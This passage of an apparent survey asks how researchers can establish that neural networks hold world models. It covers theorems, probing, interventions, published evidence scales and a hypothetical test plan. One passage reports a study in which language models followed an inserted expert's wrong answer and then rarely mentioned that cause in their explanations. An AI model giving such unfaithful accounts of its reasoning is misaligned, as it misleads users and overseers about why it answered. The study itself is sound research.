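Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. *Math for AI safety* makes a similar point about the causal theorem, which does not show whether or how the agent represents the model.

To answer one of the researcher's questions, the agent only has to distinguish values of p above some threshold from values below it. The extraction algorithm combines the answers to many such questions. An enormous table listing a first action for every goal would give the same answers, although nothing in it would look like a transition function. Like a powerful probe, the algorithm builds much of the model itself.

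But the algorithm has no other access to the world, so the information must come from the agent. Richens and colleagues infer that the agent's activations must encode a world model. This holds for the activations across many goals taken together, but it does not follow that a simple function can compute the transition probabilities from the activations for a single goal, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition would require.

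Real agents may also be competent at fewer goals than the theorem requires. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that, in that case, the same policy can fit both the true world and a model that differs from it. The paper argues that agents are typically near-optimal only at transitions that are critical to their decisions, and it certifies a model only for those parts of the world.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows how much information an optimal policy carries about the environment when the agent has a single goal. If all worlds are equally likely at first, the amount in bits is the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions. This is because swapping the effects of actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is best, so every policy is optimal in an equal share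 of worlds. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, while a full description of the world needs 1,900 probabilities.

The range of tasks therefore determines how much an agent must know about the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the more general point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test. The Othello networks that tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike may be an example.

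### Many tasks and simple functions

In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask when a network will recover the hidden variables that generate its data. They use "world model" to mean a representation of those variables, not of how they change. They assume that the network, whose tasks all depend on the hidden variables, is biased toward functions of low degree. If every input is +1 or −1, any function of the inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product.

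A simplified count shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose a hidden variable z equals x₁x₂x₃, and each task is to compute z times one further input. Computing each task directly from the inputs has degree 4. A network could instead compute z once, at degree 3, then use it for each task at degree 2.

| Number of tasks | Total degree, computed directly | Total degree, using z |
|---|---|---|
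| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 40 | 23 |

The preference for low degree favors computing z only when the network learns two or more tasks. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove a similar contrast between one task and many, then give conditions under which the preference favors representing the hidden variables themselves. Reordering the variables or reversing their signs leaves every degree unchanged, so the preference cannot rule out those versions.

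The result also depends on the network's architecture, because that affects which functions are simple for it to compute. The result describes which solution is favored, so it applies to a trained network only if training finds that solution. The Othello network, which must score 60 squares that all depend on one board, is perhaps closer to the many-task case than a network that predicts a single planet's orbit.

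### Predicting the shape of beliefs

Theory can also predict what a probe should find. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on tokens from a process with three hidden states. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The best the observer can do is to keep a belief, which consists of a probability for each state, and update it after each token:

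new b(j) ∝ P(token | j) · Σᵢ b(i) P(i → j).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the process moves, and the other factor corrects it for the token that appeared.

At each step, an example process of this kind stays in its state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.1. The table shows the observer's beliefs.

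| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.562 |
| A, A | 0.940 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.630 |
| A, B | 0.301 | 0.621 | 0.078 | 0.318 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by its own rule. In Mess3, the process that Shai and colleagues used, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

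Shai and colleagues calculated this pattern and then looked for it in the trained network's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They fitted a linear function from the activations to the observer's beliefs, and the result closely resembled the predicted fractal. A probe for the most likely state could not have shown this, because the fractal also depends on how uncertain the observer should be.

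The result is partly trivial by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standards. In the example with round numbers, the probability that the next token is A is always 0.17 + 0.49 · b(A), so a linear function can recover the whole belief from the correct output probabilities. The same holds for any process with this symmetric form. A network that predicts well must produce those probabilities, so finding the beliefs just before the output is not very surprising.

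A stricter test needs beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens, like positions 2 and 3 in the five-position counter. Shai and colleagues also studied a process with this property and found its belief geometry too, but spread across several layers instead of in the last one.

In theory, a perfect predictor needs the information in the belief because the belief contains everything the past reveals about the future. The theory doesn't prove that a network must store the belief in linear form. The evidence for linear storage comes from experiments, and the usual limits of probes apply to it.

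*What Capable Agents Must Know* extends this line of theory from prediction to action. It proves that to do well on suitable tasks in partly hidden worlds, an agent needs memory and an internal state that predicts what will happen. Unlike Cifuentes's result, this one concerns what the agent must represent, not only what a researcher can recover.

### Generating valid sequences without identifying the world

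By contrast, theorems about learning languages from examples show that a system can learn to produce only valid sequences without working out the rules.

Here a language is any set of strings, such as the legal games of Othello. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary picks one and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner gets no examples of invalid strings. Gold asked in 1967 whether a learner could always name the right language from some point on. As *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts, he proved that this is impossible even for simple families, such as the languages of finite automata.

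Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a learner that only has to produce new strings from the language, again without error from some point on. They proved that this is possible for every list of infinite candidate languages.

One example shows that a learner can generate valid strings from a language without being able to identify the language. Let Lₖ contain all negative integers and the integers from 1 to k, and let L∞ contain all integers except 0. An adversary reveals negative integers and 1 until the learner guesses L₁, then adds 2 and waits for the learner to guess L₂, and continues in this way. If the learner never guesses Lₖ after seeing k, the adversary adds no more positive integers, so the true language is Lₖ and the learner has failed to identify it. If the learner does guess each Lₖ in turn, the adversary eventually reveals every positive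 integer, so the true language is L∞ and the learner never settles on it. In both cases the learner can still generate valid strings by producing new negative integers, which belong to all of these languages.

Not every list has such an obvious safe choice. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why the learner can fail if it generates from the first language on the list that fits the examples. If that language contains the true one plus other strings, no valid example will ever contradict it.

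Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by building a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in all the earlier ones. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises why this works. The true language eventually joins the chain, and every later language is a subset of it. The learner generates from the last language in the part of the chain it has examined, so its strings are valid without it having to identify the true language.

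The learner gives up breadth, since it may use ever smaller parts of the true language, as in the example, where it never produces a positive number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this trade-off is necessary, and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* reports that later work settled the question for a large family of language models. In the chess study's terms, a network could become sound without recovering all the legal moves.

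These theorems consider the worst case. Unlike the adversary's list, training data show how often each sequence occurs, and a network's inductive bias may favour the right candidate. The impossibility result also requires infinitely many candidates. Limiting the number of states in an automaton leaves only finitely many, and a learner can then eventually identify the right one. Street maps and board games may therefore be learnable in principle.

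## In what order the claims should be established

Few real networks satisfy the assumptions of these theorems, so researchers have to build the case for a world model from separate tests. Several groups have published scales for establishing weak claims before stronger ones, but most of these groups warn that the claims do not all fall into a single order.

### Published scales

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels in how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representations. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three related criteria in 2023. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features, which are properties that a network may encode as directions in its activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows a ladder of causal questions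 from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Three other scales come from experiments. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines whether a language model's explanation of an answer depends on what caused the answer. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looks for representations of options that a model did not choose. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) uses several kinds of evidence together to reach one of four verdicts.

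| Scale | Steps | How the steps are related |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Carries information; usable; used | Later levels need not include earlier ones |
| Harding | Information; use; possible misrepresentation | Criteria for one claim, not stages |
| Shi and colleagues | Represented; accessible; identified; replaceable; causally deployed; faithfully explained | Not a universal chain of implications |
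| Joshi and colleagues | Association; intervention; counterfactual | Evidence on one rung cannot establish a claim on a higher one |
| Eftekharizadeh | Present; attributed to components; perturbable; causally used | No step implies the next |
| Sion | Content; computation; guidance of choice | No compulsory sequence |
| Cao and Wang | Unsupported; present-only; causal-use; undetermined | Causal-use requires a recoverable signal |

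At the first of the six levels, a feature is represented, which means some decoder can predict it better with the activations than without them. It is accessible if a stated class of decoder, such as linear probes, recovers its value to a chosen accuracy, and identified if researchers have also found the direction that encodes it. The fourth level requires that the network still work when researchers replace its activations with a reconstruction built from the features. The fifth requires a successful intervention, and the sixth an explanation that predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can be accessible even if the data leave its direction undetermined. A reconstruction can also preserve a network's behaviour without reproducing how the network computes it.

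On Pearl's ladder, association means that two things occur together, which a probe can show. Intervention concerns what happens, on average, when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether the output for this prompt would have differed if one activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about networks largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without an edit, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to know whether the edit changed only the property in question.

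Harding's third criterion, that a representation can be wrong, is missing from most of the other scales. Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem with glasses that flip the image entering the eye. At first the wearer reaches to the wrong side of an object, although the visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before. A test of information alone would therefore find no error. Researchers can apply the criterion to networks by examining their mistakes. If an illegal move would have been legal on the board that the network encodes, a wrong encoding probably explains the move. Most illegal moves by the chess networks did not fit this pattern.

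### Where the implications fail

Before testing whether a network uses a property, researchers have to rule out simpler explanations for a good probe score, such as information in the raw input or in an untrained network. Sion found a less obvious explanation for a probe that had to identify an option a model could have pursued but didn't. Knowing which option the model had chosen was enough to work out the answer by elimination. Sion then built pairs of environments with the same choice and candidates but different answers. On these pairs, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.18).

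Networks can encode verb tense even when their task never requires it, so a good probe score does not show that a network uses the information. An intervention can show this, but only with a demanding control. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, the models attributed them to the expert at most 6.4% of the time.

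The explanation might still have depended on the expert's choice without mentioning it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the activations that encoded which option the expert had picked, with an R² of up to 0.95. Editing along these directions changed the model's predictions during the explanation more than editing along comparable random directions did. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of this effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had picked, which a control using only random directions would not have shown.

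Cao and Wang measured how often weaker standards lead to wrong conclusions. Their protocol tests how networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as "Mary loves John" after "John loves Mary". A signal counts as *present-only* if probes can recover it. It counts as *causal-use* if editing it also changes the output more than matched controls do. The change must appear on the items where the explanation predicts it, and the edited activations must stay realistic. *Undetermined* means that the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

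They then took 41 cases in which they already knew whether the network used the signal. Treating every recoverable signal as used gave 13 false claims among the 34 unused signals. Relying on interventions without the extra checks gave 7, and the full protocol gave 1. The full protocol also identified all 7 signals that the network did use, and left 6 of the 41 cases undecided. But it was weak at distinguishing signals the network used from those it only encoded, and correctly classified only two of five held-out controls designed to be present-only. All the networks were T5 models, and the sentences were synthetic.

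A structure may still be present when the verdict is *unsupported*. For one proposed explanation, none of 36 candidate structures passed, and Cao and Wang limited their negative conclusion to the kinds of structure they had listed in advance.

A network can also use a fact that a probe decodes poorly. Suppose two unrelated facts are each true half of the time, and a network stores only the first minus the second, with 1 for true and 0 for false. When the stored value is 0, the facts are either both true or both false, and the activation doesn't show which. Even the best possible probe can therefore explain only half of the variation in either fact. But if a later layer acts on the difference, changing either fact changes the output. This example is adapted from one that Shi and colleagues use to compare decoders. Swapping activations between inputs could reveal this kind of use, but a researcher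 who stopped after a poor probe score would miss it.

A network may use a representation in one context but not in others. The attention heads Quirke studied repaired damage in their own prompts but did not carry the instruction to add or subtract into other prompts. Researchers who claim that a network uses a representation should therefore name the contexts in which they tested it.

A model can produce legal outputs without tracking a coherent state. The taxi model trained on shortest paths almost always chose legal moves but failed after most detours. Accurate prediction doesn't imply a suitable inductive bias either, since the orbit network predicted positions very well but learned forces badly from a few labels. A network can also have the right inductive bias without producing legal outputs. Scrambling the last layer of a perfect Othello network would make its moves nonsense, but a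 new last layer could still learn tasks about the board from the activations below it.

Representations can transfer well without a world model. Some pretrained models of cells helped to predict gene functions, but simple averages predicted the effect of altering a gene about as well as such models did.

### Order in training is not order of proof

Most researchers test encoding before use, and the way networks develop might seem to justify this order. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested Pythia language models of six sizes at eight points in training, on four kinds of task. At every size, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000, the earliest point tested (an AUC of at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance). The models' answers took longer to reflect the variable. The AUC of the largest model's answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last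 point, after 143,000 steps.

Xun also added the probe's direction to the activations and measured whether this favoured the right answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training point, the effect was within the range expected from random directions. Four of the other five effects were harmful, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was helpful but had disappeared by the next point tested.

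The paper's subtitle states that representations become readable before they become causal, but the results support only the claim that they become readable. Under this intervention, the variables almost never became causal in a useful way. The five exceptions among 48 comparisons are weak evidence, because about two would cross the significance threshold by chance. The early readability may also owe little to training, which the study could not check because it did not include untrained models. Xun's preregistered tests for when control emerges were inconclusive, and a smaller replication on another model family counted as weak under rules set in advance.

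The lack of causal effects does not show that the models ignored the variables. Xun edited one direction at one layer, and Jiang found that removing a single direction can have almost no effect even when a network depends on the property.

Even a clearer result about whether networks learn to encode properties before using them would not determine what researchers need to prove first. Researchers can swap activations in a trained network and show that they affect the output before training a probe. It often makes sense to start with a probe because it takes little compute and suggests where to intervene. This would be true even if networks learned to use properties before encoding them linearly.

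### Two lines of evidence

The claims are better ordered in two series than in one. The internal series covers whether the activations encode the state, whether a simple probe can read it, and whether the network uses it. The behavioural series covers whether the outputs are legal, whether the network treats whole sequences in a way that matches the true world, and whether it tends to learn functions of the state.

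Within each line of research, some claims imply others. If a linear probe predicts a property from a network's activations better than its baselines do, the activations encode that property. If a network accepts all legal continuations and no others, its outputs are legal.

Researchers can also draw one conclusion about activations from behaviour. If a network predicts different continuations after two sequences, its activations must differ somewhere. This is a weak result, because the same can be true of an untrained network. Behaviour does not show how the network arrives at its predictions. In Sion's example, an agent that turns left at a junction may have compared both routes, repeated a stored response or followed a simple local rule.

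Strong evidence from a model's internals does not guarantee good behaviour either. The taxi model trained on random walks encoded the right intersection and used that information, but still failed about half of the compression tests. The next table shows which kinds of evidence different claims need.

| Claim about an Othello network | Internal evidence | Behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations encode the board | Needed | Not needed |
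| Its moves are consistent with the rules | Not needed | Needed |
| It makes legal moves because it tracks the board | Needed | Needed |
| It made an illegal move because it encoded the wrong board | Needed | Needed |
| It has a general rule for updating the board | Needed | Needed |
| It will quickly learn new tasks about the board | Helpful | Needed |

Some claims need evidence about both the network's internals and its behaviour. Researchers have to connect the two kinds of evidence, and they can do this with an intervention, changing something inside the network and measuring how it then behaves. For example, to support the claim that a network has learned a general rule for updating the board, a researcher could edit the board encoded in the network, let the game continue for several moves, and check whether the later predictions fit the edited board.

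When the rules of the world are known, researchers have a good case for starting with behaviour. Behavioural tests establish whether there is anything to explain before the researcher chooses a layer or a probe. They can also prevent a misleading probe score, like that of the shortest-paths taxi model, from misdirecting the research. They also show which cases to examine inside the network, such as the long routes on which it fails.

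Researchers should not settle claims about a network's internals by its behaviour, though. In Cao and Wang's protocol, behaviour mainly establishes that the ability exists and contributes at most 4% of the weight in the decision. A failed behavioural test also shouldn't end the investigation, because the cause may be a weak signal or an unsuitable threshold rather than a missing world model. For ordinary language, where nobody can list the valid continuations, researchers may have to start with internal tests.

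### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often the wording of claims goes beyond the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026, on the internal workings of neural networks. They placed each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's ladder. For methods, they classed probing as association and removing or swapping activations as intervention. For wording, they classed "predicts" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

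One of the 186 claims could not be scored. Of the 185 that could, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than their evidence, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. The problem was no more common in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original scoring, with human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models rescore all the claims with the same instructions, and the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. When Opus 4.5 rescored the claims as one of the seven, its share fell to 41.9%. All seven agreed on the strength of the wording for only 34.4% of the claims, and their overall agreement on this measure missed the target set in advance. People checked the records of 43 claims against the papers and found that 84% needed no correction. The papers were not a formal sample of the field.

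The 53.5% figure depends on how the scorers treated ordinary phrases. They did not lower a claim's rung for a hedge such as "may encode", or for a qualification later in the paper. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the figure fell to 47.0%. The scoring instructions put "encodes" on the highest rung, but a checklist for researchers in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. By the checklist, someone who trains a probe and reports that the network encodes the property has not overstated anything.

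Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. The audit is stronger evidence that researchers have not agreed on what their verbs mean, which is a reason to decide what wording is permitted before running the tests.

### A test plan for a delivery network

Suppose a parcel company has trained a neural network on records of its vans' routes. Roads connect the company's 300 depots, and each depot has numbered exits. Each record lists the parcels in the van and their destinations, followed by the starting depot and then the driver's actions. An action is either an exit number or "deliver". An exit number is legal if the current depot has that exit, and "deliver" is legal if the van carries a parcel for that depot. The state is the van's current depot and the parcels still on board.

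The company knows the map, so the researcher can start with behaviour. Before running any test, the researcher writes down the thresholds and sets aside routes for a single final analysis. The researcher chooses which layer to edit by its probe accuracy on other routes. Eftekharizadeh points out that choosing a layer because an edit works there, and then reporting that it works, would amount to searching for a favourable result.

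| Claim | Test | Control | Stopping rule | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal outputs | Actions on new routes, some with forced detours | A model that sees only the last two actions | If no better, stop: there is no ability to explain | "It chooses legal actions on the tested routes" |
| Coherent sequences | Continuations after two routes to the same state, and after routes to different states | The true map with random slips at the network's error rate | If worse, drop this claim but look inside for the cause | "It treats the tested continuations much as the map does" |
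| Depot encoded and accessible | Linear probe on new routes | Probes on the raw actions and on an untrained copy | If no better, report "not established" and try swapping activations | "A linear probe can read the depot at this layer" |
| Encoding used | Edit the encoded depot and record the next action | Directions fitted to scrambled labels, with edits of equal measured size | If no better, keep the previous wording | "Changing the encoded depot changes the next action" |
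| Used in other contexts | The same edits on routes recorded during roadworks | As above | Name only the contexts that passed | "This holds on ordinary routes and during roadworks" |
| Encoding explains mistakes | Check whether illegal actions would be legal at the encoded depot | The same check with other nearby depots | If no better, don't attribute mistakes to a wrong depot | "A wrong encoded depot explains some illegal actions" |
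| Fitting inductive bias | Fine-tune on 100 labels that depend on the depot | An untrained copy, and a linear classifier on frozen activations | If no better than the untrained copy, claim nothing about new tasks | "Pretraining helps it learn the tested depot tasks" |

Not every row depends on the one before it. A network that fails the coherence test can still be given the four internal tests, and the last test can directly follow the first two. The researcher would repeat the internal tests for the parcels on board, because a network might track the depot but not the parcels.

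In a hypothetical run of this plan, the network chooses legal actions 99.9% of the time, far more often than its control. To test coherence, the researcher takes two routes to the same state and checks 30 continuations of 20 actions each, or 600 actions. A network with a perfect map and an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each check would pass about 55% of such pairs. Random errors could therefore explain nearly all of the real network's failures if it passes 52% of pairs, but not if it passes 10%.

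Suppose it passes 52%, and a linear probe finds the right depot 96% of the time, compared with 40% for the better of the two controls. The researcher then makes 200 edits, each changing the encoded depot to one where a different exit is right. The network takes the new exit 150 times. It does so 12 times after edits along random directions and 80 times after edits along directions fitted to scrambled labels. The part of the effect that depends on the depot is therefore about 35 percentage points (75 − 40), give or take 9. Comparing only with random directions would have put it at 69 points (75 − 6).

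Finally, suppose that during roadworks the edits do no better than the scrambled directions. The company could then write, "On ordinary routes, the network's choice of exit depends partly on an encoding of the van's depot." For routes with roadworks, it could say only "use of the encoded depot not established". It could not claim that the network has learned the map, or that the network ignores the depot during roadworks.
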